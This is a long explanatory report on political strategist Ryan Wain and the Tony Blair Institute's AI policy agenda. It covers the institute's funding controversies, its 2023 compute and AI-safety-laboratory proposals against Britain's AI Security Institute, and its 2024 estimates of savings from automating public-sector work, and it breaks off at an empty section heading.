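# Ryan Wain and the Tony Blair Institute's plan to rebuild the British state around AI

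## Ryan Wain, the Tony Blair Institute and who pays for its work

Ryan Wain is a British political strategist who directs policy and politics at the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), the not-for-profit think tank and government consultancy that former Labour prime minister Tony Blair founded in 2016. Since 2023 TBI has urged Britain to reorganise its government around artificial intelligence. It wants the state to have far more computing power, run a national laboratory for AI safety, automate much of the public sector's routine work, and issue a digital ID that people would use to prove who they are and use public services.

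British governments have taken up enough of TBI's ideas to make its agenda worth following closely. In May 2024, TBI proposed a single entry point to NHS data and a home for that data outside the NHS. In their *New Statesman* investigation, *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) found both ideas in Labour's later ten-year plan for the health service. They also found that a TBI employee, still paid by TBI, had joined the small team working on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's January 2025 plan for AI infrastructure and adoption.

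Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, was prime minister when the first reports appeared in 2023. Keir Starmer took over for Labour in July 2024, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, succeeded him in July 2026. Burnham seemed the least natural ally of the three because in May 2026 he had complained that an essay by Blair on Labour's future ignored inequality. At TBI's summer party on 13 July, Blair wished Burnham well and added that the country needed a plan, according to *The Blairite truths, still eternal* (Rentoul, 2026).

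### From advertising to policy

Wain came to politics through advertising. He spent about a decade in the private sector, according to *Ryan Wain*, a speaker's biography from the French think tank Institut Montaigne. At the agency TBWA he ran campaigns for the Labour Party, Airbnb, Lidl and BNP Paribas, and he then became chief marketing officer of the Unlimited Group. His first listed role at TBI was strategic adviser to the institute and to Blair.

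The Tony Blair Institute's *Ryan Wain* page listed him as "Senior Director, Policy & Politics" in August 2026, and this is the title to prefer because TBI employs him. He was executive director for politics, insight and engagement in November 2023, when the New Statesman interviewed him for *The Policy Ask with Ryan Wain*. Other hosts have introduced him as "Executive Director, Politics" or, on Matt Forde's Political Party's *Show 384. Ryan Wain*, as "Director of Policy and Politics". Some of these titles are probably out of date and others loose versions of the current one, but none suggests a different job.

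Asked in the 2023 interview what Britain was getting right, Wain named the AI summit that the government had hosted that month, and said it showed the country "finally recognising" that technology had changed everything. He thought democracy was the best idea available but badly executed. He said it rewarded mediocrity, responded to the loudest voices and had "an efficacy problem". TBI's case for rebuilding the state starts from a similar complaint, that the 20th-century model of government is no longer fit for purpose.

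### A think tank attached to a consultancy

Tom McTague, in a profile of TBI for the website UnHerd, described a policy team that tries to shape national debate and a delivery team that manages projects for governments around the world. The delivery work is much less visible in Britain, but it makes up a great deal of what TBI does. UnHerd (2023) reported that some insiders saw TBI as a "McKinsey for world leaders". Solomon Hughes, a critic of Blair writing in the socialist *Morning Star*, found that most of TBI's $121 million income in 2022 came from advising foreign governments.

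The Tony Blair Institute's turnover had reached $161.3 million by 2024, though it made a small loss that year. Its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) lists an average of 786 employees, a presence in more than 40 countries and 122 active projects. Blair is executive chairman and takes no pay, but he has formal control as the company's only member.

More than 90 per cent of those 122 projects involved what TBI calls technology-driven support to governments. The same document describes TBI's "central thesis" as the Reimagined State, its name for public services redesigned around data, digital ID and AI. Apart from any donor's interests, the institute has its own stake in this argument, because a government that accepts the thesis is a likely customer for help in carrying it out. The thesis may still be right, but that stake is a reason to check the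 numbers behind it and to look for evidence from people who do not sell the advice.

### Who wrote the papers

TBI published most of its British work on AI under Future of Britain, its programme of UK policy papers and conferences. TBI's profile of Wain credits him with having "conceived, led and delivered" the programme, including two conferences and a policy agenda. *Ryan Wain*, a conference biography published by Progressive Governance, has the same wording, so his employer is the only source for this claim. Starmer, then leader of the opposition, appeared with Blair at the July 2023 conference. At the next one, a year later and five days after Starmer's election victory, Blair called AI the "game-changer" that the new government needed.

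Wain leads the programme, but the credits on its major AI papers mostly go to other people. The series began in February 2023 with *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), which called for a "strategic state", meaning a government organised around science and technology. Much of the report's appeal lay in Blair's pairing with William Hague, a former Conservative leader. The two men launched it with a joint article in *The Times*. In his science policy newsletter, *S&T*, Phillips called the report the product of "a great team effort".

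The June 2023 report on AI, the second titled *A New National Purpose*, has four authors, Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth, and seven listed contributors. Blair and Hague signed the foreword. Wain is not named as an author or contributor. He is also not among the eleven contributors to the May 2024 paper on automating government work, which TBI produced with the AI company Faculty. He is a named contributor to the January 2026 paper on redesigning public services, but the credit does not show which passages or ideas were his.

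Wain's profile lists 56 "insights" under his own name, so it seems unlikely that TBI left him off the title pages of the 2023 and 2024 papers simply because he is a manager. More likely, others did the technical and economic work in those papers, while Wain ran the programme around them and argued for its conclusions in public. He has often done so, including in the Debatable Discussions podcast episode *In conversation with Ryan Wain, Executive Director of Politics at the TBI*, where he discussed TBI's plan for digital ID. It is fair to hold him to the agenda as its advocate, but not to attribute a particular estimate in the Faculty paper to him.

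Westgarth, named in the June 2023 credits, was the TBI employee who later joined the action plan team. Kirsty Innes, another of the seven contributors, ran TBI's digital government unit, moved to the think tank Labour Together, and in September 2025 became a special adviser in the science and technology department, according to Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin in *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*. If TBI's ideas reached ministers partly through people who worked there, these two are better examples than Wain.

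### Larry Ellison's money

The largest dispute about TBI concerns Larry Ellison, the American billionaire who founded Oracle. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing, and has earned £1.1 billion from the UK public sector since the start of 2022. Geoghegan and Bulman, working with the newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, calculated that Ellison's personal foundation had given or pledged at least £257 million to TBI since 2021. For comparison, they put the yearly income of Policy Exchange and of the Institute for Public Policy Research, two well-known British think tanks, at £4.3 million.

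The headline figure for Ellison's funding combines gifts and pledges. Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair's Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, a partner's version of the investigation, lists $130 million in gifts between 2021 and 2023 and $218 million in pledges since. TBI's turnover over those three years was roughly $350 million (the 2021 figure is calculated from the reported growth in 2022). If TBI booked the gifts as they arrived, Ellison supplied a little over a third of its income in that period. TBI has described him as one among many major funders. It may well have many, but few organisations could easily absorb the loss of a third of their income.

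The reporters interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymously, and obtained official documents under freedom of information law. They said there was no suggestion of illegality. They present several kinds of evidence about what the money bought, if anything, and not all of it supports the same conclusion.

By 2023 TBI and Oracle were holding joint retreats, one executive came to sit on both boards, and a TBI employee's job was "scaling and managing" the partnership. A former senior adviser called the two organisations "inseparable" on technology policy. TBI answered that they are separate, that it works with Oracle to support some of the world's poorest countries, and that it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests" or any other supplier's. Macon-Cooney, TBI's chief policy strategist and first author on the June 2023 report, said there was no conflict of interest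 and that TBI ringfences donations.

Other evidence shows that TBI's recommendations suited Oracle. At a conference in Dubai in February 2025, Ellison told Blair that governments should unify their data, and complained that NHS data was "fragmented". Two weeks later TBI published a paper on a national data library that used the same word to describe British data in general. The coincidence is striking but weak evidence of his influence, because institutes do not usually write a long policy paper in a fortnight, and TBI had made its proposals on access to NHS data nine months earlier. But Ellison's gifts began in 2021, so the earlier papers do not show what TBI would have recommended without him.

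An August 2024 paper on NHS records is harder to dismiss because it discusses particular suppliers. TBI saw "good reasons" to build new digital health records on an existing system run by Oracle, and called using a rival system from Palantir "a controversial option". A reader would want to know about TBI's tie to Oracle before accepting this comparison, although an adviser without that tie could have reached the same view, since Palantir's NHS contract was controversial. TBI replied that it works with technology companies because it believes in technology, that it stays impartial when it supports governments, and that governments alone choose their suppliers.

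Official documents show that Blair also lobbied Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He told Kyle that there was "no other route to growth" than AI, and encouraged him to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a for-profit research institute in Oxford that Ellison funds. In May 2025 Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the national data library. The government said that it consults a wide range of stakeholders and publishes details of ministers' meetings. Blair was plainly trying to get his donor's institute access to a minister, but this doesn't show that TBI changed its policy papers for Ellison.

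The nearest thing to evidence that TBI's advice changed comes from former staff. Two recalled that senior colleagues began cutting sections about risks from their draft reports. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, who worked on vaccine delivery in Africa for TBI in 2022 and 2023 and spoke under his own name, said his superiors dismissed his warnings about power supply and cybersecurity. The share of TBI's client countries receiving technology-related support rose from one in five in 2020 to more than four in five in 2022. This rise fits the staff's account of a change in culture after the large gifts. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the pandemic and Blair's own enthusiasm pushed TBI towards technology and Ellison paid for work he already liked.

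Nothing in the published investigation shows Ellison or Oracle asking TBI to change a recommendation to the British government, and Wain does not appear in it. It does show that they and TBI have a strong shared interest, and that the donations are large enough that staff might adjust their recommendations without being asked. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that TBI presents the gains from AI as inevitable and urges the NHS to buy in technology when it could build the capacity itself. Her criticism does not depend on anyone's motives, and readers can check it against TBI's papers.

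### Corporate members and the party conference

A second row, in September 2026, was more closely connected to Wain. In *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"*, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) drew on internal documents about TBI's Global Network for Change, a membership scheme for companies. Associate membership cost $25,000 a year, and higher tiers cost more. Members included BP, Uber, Amazon and Microsoft. The benefits included "networking" around party conferences and a more active role in some policy programmes. The *Financial Times* reported the same fee that month.

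TBI was about to host 21 events at Labour's conference, with about 14 ministers speaking. Uber's UK policy director would discuss self-driving cars on a panel with the roads minister, and the president of the software company ServiceNow would introduce a conversation with the defence secretary. TBI disclosed that the companies supported these events but not that they belonged to the network. Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption said the arrangement "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme".

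TBI denied "anything improper or contrary to rules". It compared the scheme to the sponsorship any organisation uses to cover event costs, said it does not lobby for members, and pointed to a "rigorous independence policy". When Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony's minor tantrum*, followed up with a single anonymous source's claim that one company had paid £500,000 to join, TBI accused him of a partisan agenda and declined to answer.

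As far as has been reported, Wain only advertised the events. Before the conference he celebrated having "more serving cabinet ministers than we've ever hosted" and described the venue as a place where people with power meet people with ideas. Boasting about access was awkward given what the companies were paying for, but it is not evidence that he sold memberships or let a member shape a paper.

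The lobbying rules settle little here because their test is narrow. In December 2025 the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists cleared TBI of unregistered consultant lobbying over a meeting with the investment minister that January. According to its *Summary of investigation* (2025), the case depended on whether TBI had contacted a minister on behalf of a paying client, and TBI gave assurances that nobody at the meeting was one. A philanthropist who funds an institute's general work is not obviously a client, and a company that speaks to a minister from a sponsored platform is speaking on its own behalf.

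Official records of ministers' meetings have gaps as well. In *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions*, Corderoy and Geoghegan (2026) found that the Ministry of Justice had removed a June 2025 meeting between Blair and Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, from its public register. The ministry said the meeting was party-political and that officials had declared it by mistake. A month after the meeting, the ministry quoted TBI in a press release about using AI to prevent violence in prisons. It holds no record of what Blair and Mahmood discussed.

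## The 2023 reports on computing power and AI safety, and how their safety proposals fared

In their February 2023 report, Blair and Hague noted that Britain's productivity had stagnated for almost 15 years, real incomes had been flat or falling, and public services could not offer enough capacity at a decent quality and a bearable cost. Private companies had used technology to make software and electronics cheaper, and Blair and Hague wanted the state to do the same for its own services.

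Blair and Hague's strategic state would have a strong unit at the centre of government to drive the work with the prime minister's authority. Experts would take decisions in their own fields, and fewer officials could veto a project. The government would lead the development of "sovereign" (British-controlled) AI systems and use them across public services. They also proposed linked health data, a digital ID and an agency to buy experimental technology. In the long run, they expected the state to do fewer things and do them better.

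Their main example was the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. They argued that it succeeded because ministers exempted it from normal government processes, and that nobody had reformed those processes since. The example shows what a few experts can do with money and freedom, but the taskforce had a single goal, to obtain vaccines quickly, and "use AI to improve the state" is a much less clear one. The June report on AI acknowledges that a new AI task force would have to spend its first months finding out which problems to work on.

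### Ten times the computing power

The June report applied the February argument to AI. Much of it concerned compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The government already planned to have an exascale supercomputer, capable of at least a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026. It was also considering a proposal for a national research resource of 3,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI.

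Blair and Hague thought this far too little. They estimated that in 2026 the whole British state would have roughly the compute that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had needed to train its GPT-4 model in 2022, and researchers in many fields would have to share it. The 3,000 chips were a tenth of the number OpenAI had used on one model.

So they asked for ten times as many chips, and for exascale capacity within a year, with the government renting computer time if it could not build fast enough. They put the state's total spending on AI at £200 million to £300 million a year. They wrote that to be a serious player, Britain needed extra resources on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway with a budget in the tens of billions of pounds. They wanted ministers to find the money by cutting other major commitments, which they did not name.

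The urgency came from a projection that the largest models would have about a million times as much compute behind them within a decade. Their compute was doubling about every six months, which would mean 20 doublings in ten years. Blair and Hague doubted that this rate would fully hold, but added that even under Moore's Law, the slower historical trend of a doubling every two years, existing models would be 32 times cheaper to train after a decade.

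By their two figures, if compute becomes 32 times cheaper, a training run a million times larger still costs more than 30,000 times as much. Even from a starting cost of $100 million, that comes to more than $3 trillion, or about a year's output of the British economy. The millionfold figure is best read as an illustration of exponential growth, and the case for more compute does not depend on it.

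By the same arithmetic, the frontier would overtake the proposed tenfold increase in about 20 months, because tenfold is about 3.3 doublings and each takes six months. Blair and Hague asked for regular reviews of the resource's size, but keeping pace would have meant multiplying the budget repeatedly, which no chancellor was likely to promise.

The exascale machine did not arrive within a year. Sunak's government chose Edinburgh as the site in October 2023. In August 2024 Labour shelved the project, by then priced at £800 million, saying the previous government had announced it without setting aside the money. In June 2025, five months after the AI Opportunities Action Plan set a new target for public compute, the government reversed that decision and committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer at Edinburgh. Ministers had accepted that Britain needed a large public machine, but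 two years later than TBI wanted and on a far smaller scale than HS2.

Blair and Hague attached safety conditions to the use of the national computing resource. They took the idea of "tiered access" from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Researchers who wanted more of the resource would face more outside scrutiny and have to show that they would use it responsibly. Tiered access would not affect companies with their own data centres, so the report also proposed that firms selling very large amounts of compute should check who their customers were, as banks do, and that developers should report any training run above a compute threshold, such as the amount used to train GPT-4.

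### Sentinel

The largest safety proposal was a national laboratory, given the placeholder name Sentinel, that would test, understand and control advanced AI. Blair and Hague argued that competition discouraged private companies from putting safety first, and that government could not regulate systems its own staff did not understand. They wanted the same programme to do the research and devise the regulation, since nobody yet knew which rules would work.

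Sentinel had three objectives. First, its researchers would develop ways to examine and contain advanced models while working out rules for them, and would keep some tests private so that developers could not train models on them. Second, they would stay close enough to the frontier to give Britain and its partners trustworthy advice, without advancing capabilities themselves. Third, they would look beyond large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for kinds of AI that people could interpret and control more easily.

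The report's boldest idea was that Sentinel, as part of its advisory work, might assess when "super-intelligent" capabilities were likely to arrive within two years and "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities". Blair and Hague did not explain what would trigger a slowdown, who would have to agree to it or who would check that companies complied. In *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*, an interview for the technology site Sifted, Smith (2023) found Blair "not quite sure how it should work", which was a fair criticism on this point. Still, TBI had accepted in print that AI might at some stage need to advance more slowly.

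The report listed conditions without which it expected Sentinel to fail:

- enough money to work at the cutting edge, with the roughly £1 billion a year that DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, had been spending as a reference point
- the freedom to hire and spend quickly, on the model of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the government's funder of high-risk research
- a technical expert in charge, such as the head of a leading company's laboratory
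- security tight enough to contain dangerous models and keep them from hostile actors

Access to companies' models would grow in stages. Developers might begin by pledging to hand over their code and other details. If enough countries supported the scheme, that pledge could become a legal requirement, and international law could compel companies above a certain size to join. Developers might also have to run Sentinel's evaluations before supplying their most capable models to member governments.

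Blair and Hague hoped this would grow within five years into an international regulator resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Sentinel would be its "brain", providing the research behind its rules. Britain would launch the laboratory at once and invite allies to join, then set up a domestic AI regulator alongside it in the medium term. The plan's weak point was that Britain could open a laboratory on its own but would need other governments' help to compel the companies it needed to examine, most of which were American.

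To help fund Sentinel, the report proposed ending the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. More than a dozen leading research universities back the institute, according to Times Higher Education. Blair and Hague argued that it had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge, and that a lack of money did not fully explain the failure, since Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal, had done first-rate work on a modest budget. The Turing would have kept its work on "digital twins", computer models that mirror real objects and systems. The institute was still operating in September 2024, when its director of public policy co-wrote TBI's advice on an AI bill.

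### What Britain built instead

Britain's public body for testing advanced AI grew out of a government task force, not Sentinel. The government launched the task force in April 2023, two months before the TBI report, which welcomed it. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who has held several government roles, helped design the task force, according to the magazine Time. In June 2023, several developers agreed to give it priority access to their models for safety testing. It later became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. TBI may have strengthened the case for a body that ministers were already building.

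AISI does much of the testing that Blair and Hague wanted from Sentinel. Its staff examine the most powerful models before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, reported that in 2026 AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models of Anthropic, an American AI company. That is an achievement for a government team, and it suggests that companies will give access to testers they trust.

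They do so by agreement, however. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, delay its release or make a developer fix it. Sentinel would have begun with the same voluntary access, but with the option to make it compulsory later. It was also meant to help run an international regulator and coordinate a slowdown, neither of which is AISI's job.

The two also differ in scale. According to TBI's own 2024 figures, the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, or about £65 million a year. Blair and Hague had warned that Sentinel would be better left unfunded than funded too poorly to matter globally. AISI's access to Mythos suggests that they overestimated how much money testing needs to matter globally. They may still have been right about the wider programme, since inventing safer kinds of AI costs far more than examining other people's.

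Geoff Mulgan, who ran the Strategy Unit in Blair's government, makes a more basic objection in *The AI distraction playbook* (2026). He calls AISI's testing important but very narrow, and treats the focus on model safety as one of the ways the industry has avoided legislation. His history is too simple, because some developers and many researchers sincerely wanted the tests. But he is right that testing does not replace law, since AISI can find and report a danger but the company decides what to do about it.

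### From Sentinel to the "techlash"

The Tony Blair Institute's tone had begun to shift by the time the government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. TBI's paper *As the UK's AI Safety Summit Approaches* (2023) dealt mostly with scientific discovery, data and investment. It covered safety in a short passage near the end, where TBI insisted that there could be "no trade-off between AI safety and progress". This is more a slogan than a policy, because a slowdown of the kind Sentinel might have coordinated would trade progress for safety.

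Wain praised the summit in his New Statesman interview but did not mention the dangers of AI. He seems to have said little else about AI safety in public. It is unknown whether he supported Sentinel, a slowdown or a tougher law, and TBI's papers do not show his personal views.

In September 2024, Labour was drafting an AI bill, reportedly intended to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), by six authors from the Tony Blair Institute and several universities, broadly supported a narrow bill but urged ministers not to rush it. It proposed that AISI be independent in law and report publicly on whether companies complied. Enforcement would be left to existing regulators, to ministers in the meantime, and perhaps one day to a new regulator.

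They argued that AISI should stay out of enforcement because companies would trust it less if it could punish them. This is a serious argument, and the later access to Mythos supports it. It is also compatible with the 2023 plan for Britain, in which Sentinel would advise a separate regulator. But the advice on access to models had become much more cautious. The 2023 report had described a possible legal duty to open up models for inspection. The 2024 paper warned that if Britain sought too much access, other countries might demand the same and put companies' intellectual property at risk.

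The contributors to the 2024 paper included a co-founder of Anthropic, policy staff from Microsoft and Meta, AI safety researchers, and Gina Neff, the critic of TBI's approach to the NHS. TBI noted that not all of them endorsed every point. The paper was a compromise among people with different interests, so it is weaker evidence of TBI's own views, although the institute convened the group and published the result.

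No bill followed, and the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) turned to public opinion. Its *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025) reported a poll with Ipsos in which 39 per cent of respondents saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent saw it as an opportunity. Among people who had never used AI, 56 per cent saw it as a risk, against 26 per cent of weekly users. TBI stressed this gap, but the poll cannot show that using AI makes people trust it, because people who already distrust it may avoid using it.

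Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* quoted Jakob Mökander, TBI's director of science and technology policy, who co-wrote the 2024 paper. He thought Britain had little chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI, and that its best hope was to lead in adopting it. In 2023 Blair and Hague had wanted Britain to do both. Public distrust became the main obstacle once the focus shifted to adoption, and TBI began to discuss safety largely as a way to overcome that distrust.

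By July 2026 TBI was calling the obstacle the "AI techlash". *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) reported that 45 per cent of British adults saw AI as a risk to society and 16 per cent as an opportunity. The 2025 question was about the economy, so the two polls do not show a trend. TBI criticised governments for answering such fears with bans and moratoriums, especially on new data centres. It compared these to the backlash against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima, which in its view deprived many countries of decades of clean energy.

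In the commentary, TBI still wanted independent bodies to test and certify AI systems and audit the companies behind them. It also wanted redress for people harmed by the systems. It has backed some transparency duties for developers, which it has likened to the ingredients list on food. But the commentary said frontier development would continue whatever any one country did, and it did not mention a coordinated slowdown.

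Three months earlier, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, had also warned of a "techlash" unless ministers showed who would gain from AI, and had proposed a public fund to share the profits (IPPR 2026). TBI mentions redistribution as something for governments to develop and test, but its main answer is better public services, which would do little for someone who has lost a job to AI.

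Blair repeated the warning in September 2026. A former Anthropic researcher had just accused developers of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had backed calls to "pace" work at the frontier. *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that TBI opposed both leaving the companies unchecked and halting development, and that it again proposed much more independent testing. Blair wrote that AI was neither a good thing nor a bad thing but "simply the thing", and that governments could not protect themselves by ignoring it.

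Strictly, Blair's warning does not contradict the 2023 report. He was mainly urging countries not to hold back their own use of AI, whereas Sentinel would have helped coordinate a slowdown among the developers of the most advanced systems. TBI already favoured light regulation in 2023, when it wanted Britain to have looser rules than the EU, with expert regulators. It has supported independent testing throughout.

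But TBI has changed its positions as well as its emphasis. It went from considering compulsory access to models to warning against asking for too much, and from seeking a place near the frontier to settling for adoption. It also dropped the idea of a slowdown just as leading developers were starting to take it seriously. AISI's existence explains why TBI stopped asking for a laboratory, but not why it stopped asking for the powers that AISI lacks.

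### Burnham and human control

Burnham has moved closer to the 2023 report's concerns about AI than TBI has lately. At Labour's conference in September 2026, he promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a global code for AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw no need for a British bill. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports Narayan's argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.

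This is a poor substitute for a safety policy, since it does nothing about models that American or Chinese companies build and people in Britain use. It also reverses TBI's argument, because Blair and Hague had warned that Britain's shortage of compute might leave it with no say over AI, and Narayan was now offering that shortage as a safeguard.

On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His warning about losing control of AI had reached the party-political debate by early December, when PoliticsHome published *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being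 Drawn On AI?* (2026).

Blair and Hague had recommended something similar in 2023. They called for a global declaration of principles, open to China, that would preserve human authority over AI. There is no sign that Burnham took the idea from them, and human control was already a common theme of international statements. They saw the declaration as the easy part, and also wanted enforceable rules among the major powers, a UN framework for the most urgent dangers, and a laboratory with the expertise to check compliance. Burnham already has such a laboratory in AISI, but he has indicated that international principles should come before a British law, so AISI's access still depends on the companies' consent.

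## 2024: the plan to automate government work and the estimate of what it would save

While TBI's interest in safety faded, its plans for using AI inside government became much more detailed. The main one was *Governing in the Age of AI*, which TBI published jointly with the AI company Faculty in May 2024, about six weeks before the general election. Iosad, Railton and Westgarth wrote it, and Blair signed the foreword with Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive.

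TBI's argument starts from what it calls the "doom loop". Public services depend on labour, so their costs rise with wages even when each worker gets no more done. Governments respond by holding down pay and delaying investment. Good staff then leave, backlogs grow, and ministers go from one crisis to the next. TBI thought that neither spending more on this system nor cutting it back would work, and that AI offered a way out.

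### What TBI and Faculty wanted to build

An "AI Mission Control" in 10 Downing Street would run the programme, and its chief executive would report to the prime minister. A senior Treasury minister would take charge of digital technology across government. Under a "Bezos mandate", named after Amazon's founder, every department would have to give other departments a secure, documented way to use its data. The government would pay AI specialists at least 75 per cent of what private companies offered. It would also train its own language model for national security, adapt another to give legal advice, and negotiate good rates with cloud companies, including Oracle, whose founder funds TBI.

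TBI also wanted the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, to review how it judges value for money, so that departments could tolerate more failure. This makes sense because officials who expect blame for every failed experiment won't try many. But the programme's savings were very uncertain, and a strict auditor was well placed to find out whether they were real.

Under the plan, every citizen would have a "digital public assistant" by 2030. This app or voice service would check official records in the background, tell people which services they qualify for and ask for any missing information. Civil servants would work alongside AI helpers, and ministers would test policies on a "National Policy Twin", a model that draws on government data. TBI cites Portugal as one precedent for the assistant. The state there matches its records with those of energy companies to find people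 entitled to a cheaper tariff, then enrols them automatically. The Portuguese scheme relies mostly on linking data, which suggests that Britain could get some of the benefit without generative AI.

Faculty had an obvious interest in the plan because it sells AI systems and consultancy to public bodies. During the pandemic it built the system NHS England used to forecast Covid admissions. A government that followed the advice would buy or build AI tools, which TBI said "could number in the hundreds or thousands". Faculty's experience probably made the proposals more practical, but the joint paper is not independent evidence that such tools save more than they cost.

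### The work AI would take over

Much of the work TBI wanted to automate was routine: sorting benefit claims, drafting replies to freedom of information requests, summarising consultations, taking notes and managing diaries. It argued that tools already in use in a few places could clear backlogs within one parliament if the government adopted them everywhere, though some of its examples rely on large assumptions.

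Teachers in England work about 12 hours of unpaid overtime a week, and TBI said AI could save them that much time. By TBI's own figures, they spend 13 to 15 hours a week planning lessons and marking, so AI would have to take over at least 80 per cent of that work.

TBI also expected better sorting of cases to clear 290,000 new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in three months. This assumed that caseworkers would get through 90 per cent more cases, a figure taken from analysts who used AI to sort crime referrals at the National Crime Agency. Sorting referrals is a different job from deciding how far an illness limits someone's life. TBI's more cautious estimate was that a 30 per cent increase would clear the backlog in ten months for less than £100,000, but it had no trial on disability claims to support the 30 per cent figure either.

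The Department for Work and Pensions is a firmer example because it reports results rather than projections. Its automation team, set up in 2017, had saved more than 2 million working hours and £54 million. AI summaries of public consultations might save another £65.8 million a year across government. These sums are worthwhile, but TBI's headline figure was a gain of £40 billion a year after costs, about 600 times the saving on consultations. Nearly all of that gain had to come from a much broader estimate covering almost every job in the public sector.

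Other estimates at the time were just as large, ranging from £18 billion to £58 billion a year, according to a researcher interviewed by Think Digital Partners.

The Tony Blair Institute's press release, *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024), gave an even larger figure. The £200 billion is £40 billion a year multiplied by five, which assumes the whole public sector could adopt AI on the first day. In July, TBI allowed for a rollout over two parliaments and estimated the net saving in the first five years at £15 billion, less than a tenth of the figure it gave in May.

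### From 19,281 tasks to £37 billion

The July figures come from the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024). TBI used the same method again that November in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024), a report on private companies. It worked in five steps:

1. TBI took 19,281 work tasks from O*NET, an American database that describes more than 900 occupations.
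2. Its researchers tried out GPT-4 on about 200 of these tasks. They compared the answers with expert assessments and published studies, and refined their instructions until the answers matched closely.
3. GPT-4 sorted all the tasks by features that might prevent AI from doing them, such as the working environment or an ethical objection. The results went into a new prompt, along with a provisional verdict on whether AI could do the task.
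4. GPT-4 then chose the type of AI that each task would need, from free chatbots to advanced robots, estimated how much time it would save, and judged whether it would be worth the cost.
5. TBI weighted each task by its share of working time to get a figure for every occupation, and matched the occupations to British workers in the Labour Force Survey.

TBI mainly improved the instructions it gave GPT-4. It has said that it "trained" and fine-tuned GPT-4, which could suggest that it altered the model, but it has also explained that it did the training "by prompting it with a rubric of rules".

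TBI estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. The public sector's wage bill was £240 billion in 2022–23, and a fifth of that is £48 billion. TBI assumed that AI would reduce unpaid overtime, not staff numbers, in professions with severe shortages. These employ 2.3 million people, including doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers. This assumption lowered the saving to about a sixth of the wage bill, or £41 billion a year. Subtracting £4 billion in long-run operating costs leaves £37 billion.

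To count saved time as money in this way, TBI had to assume that the government would employ fewer people. It put the reduction at about a million workers, or a sixth of the workforce. But if the 2.3 million workers in shortage professions keep their jobs, more than one in four of the other 3.7 million jobs would go. *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024) gave longer-run figures of 1.15 million job cuts and about £24 billion in redundancy payments, or roughly £21,000 a job.

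TBI said that ministers could instead spend the gains on more frontline staff. Taxpayers would then get better services rather than a lower bill. TBI's projection that AI could leave the national debt 27 percentage points of GDP lower by 2050 depends on the job cuts.

TBI was more cautious about private companies. In the scenario it thought most likely, only a quarter of the time AI saved would lead to job cuts, because firms would keep most of the affected staff and produce more. A public service can also do more with the same people, but that doesn't bring in extra revenue.

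The table below is an illustration, not a TBI forecast. It assumes that the £41 billion is correct and that running costs stay at £4 billion a year, and varies only the share of saved time that becomes useful output or lower spending.

| Share of saved time put to use | Value a year | Value after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (TBI's estimate) | £41 billion | £37 billion |
| Half | £20.5 billion | £16.5 billion |
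| A quarter | £10.3 billion | £6.3 billion |
| A tenth | £4.1 billion | £0.1 billion |

If half the time saved is wasted, the net gain falls by 55 per cent, because the costs stay the same. The programme would still be a very good investment in the long run, but the margin is much smaller in the first five years. TBI expected costs to average £4 billion a year over that period, or £20 billion in total, so a net saving of £15 billion implies benefits of about £35 billion. If those benefits were halved, the programme would lose about £2.5 billion, unless fewer redundancies reduced its costs. Ministers could easily face the next election when the costs are visible but the savings have not yet arrived.

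### Asking GPT-4 what AI can do

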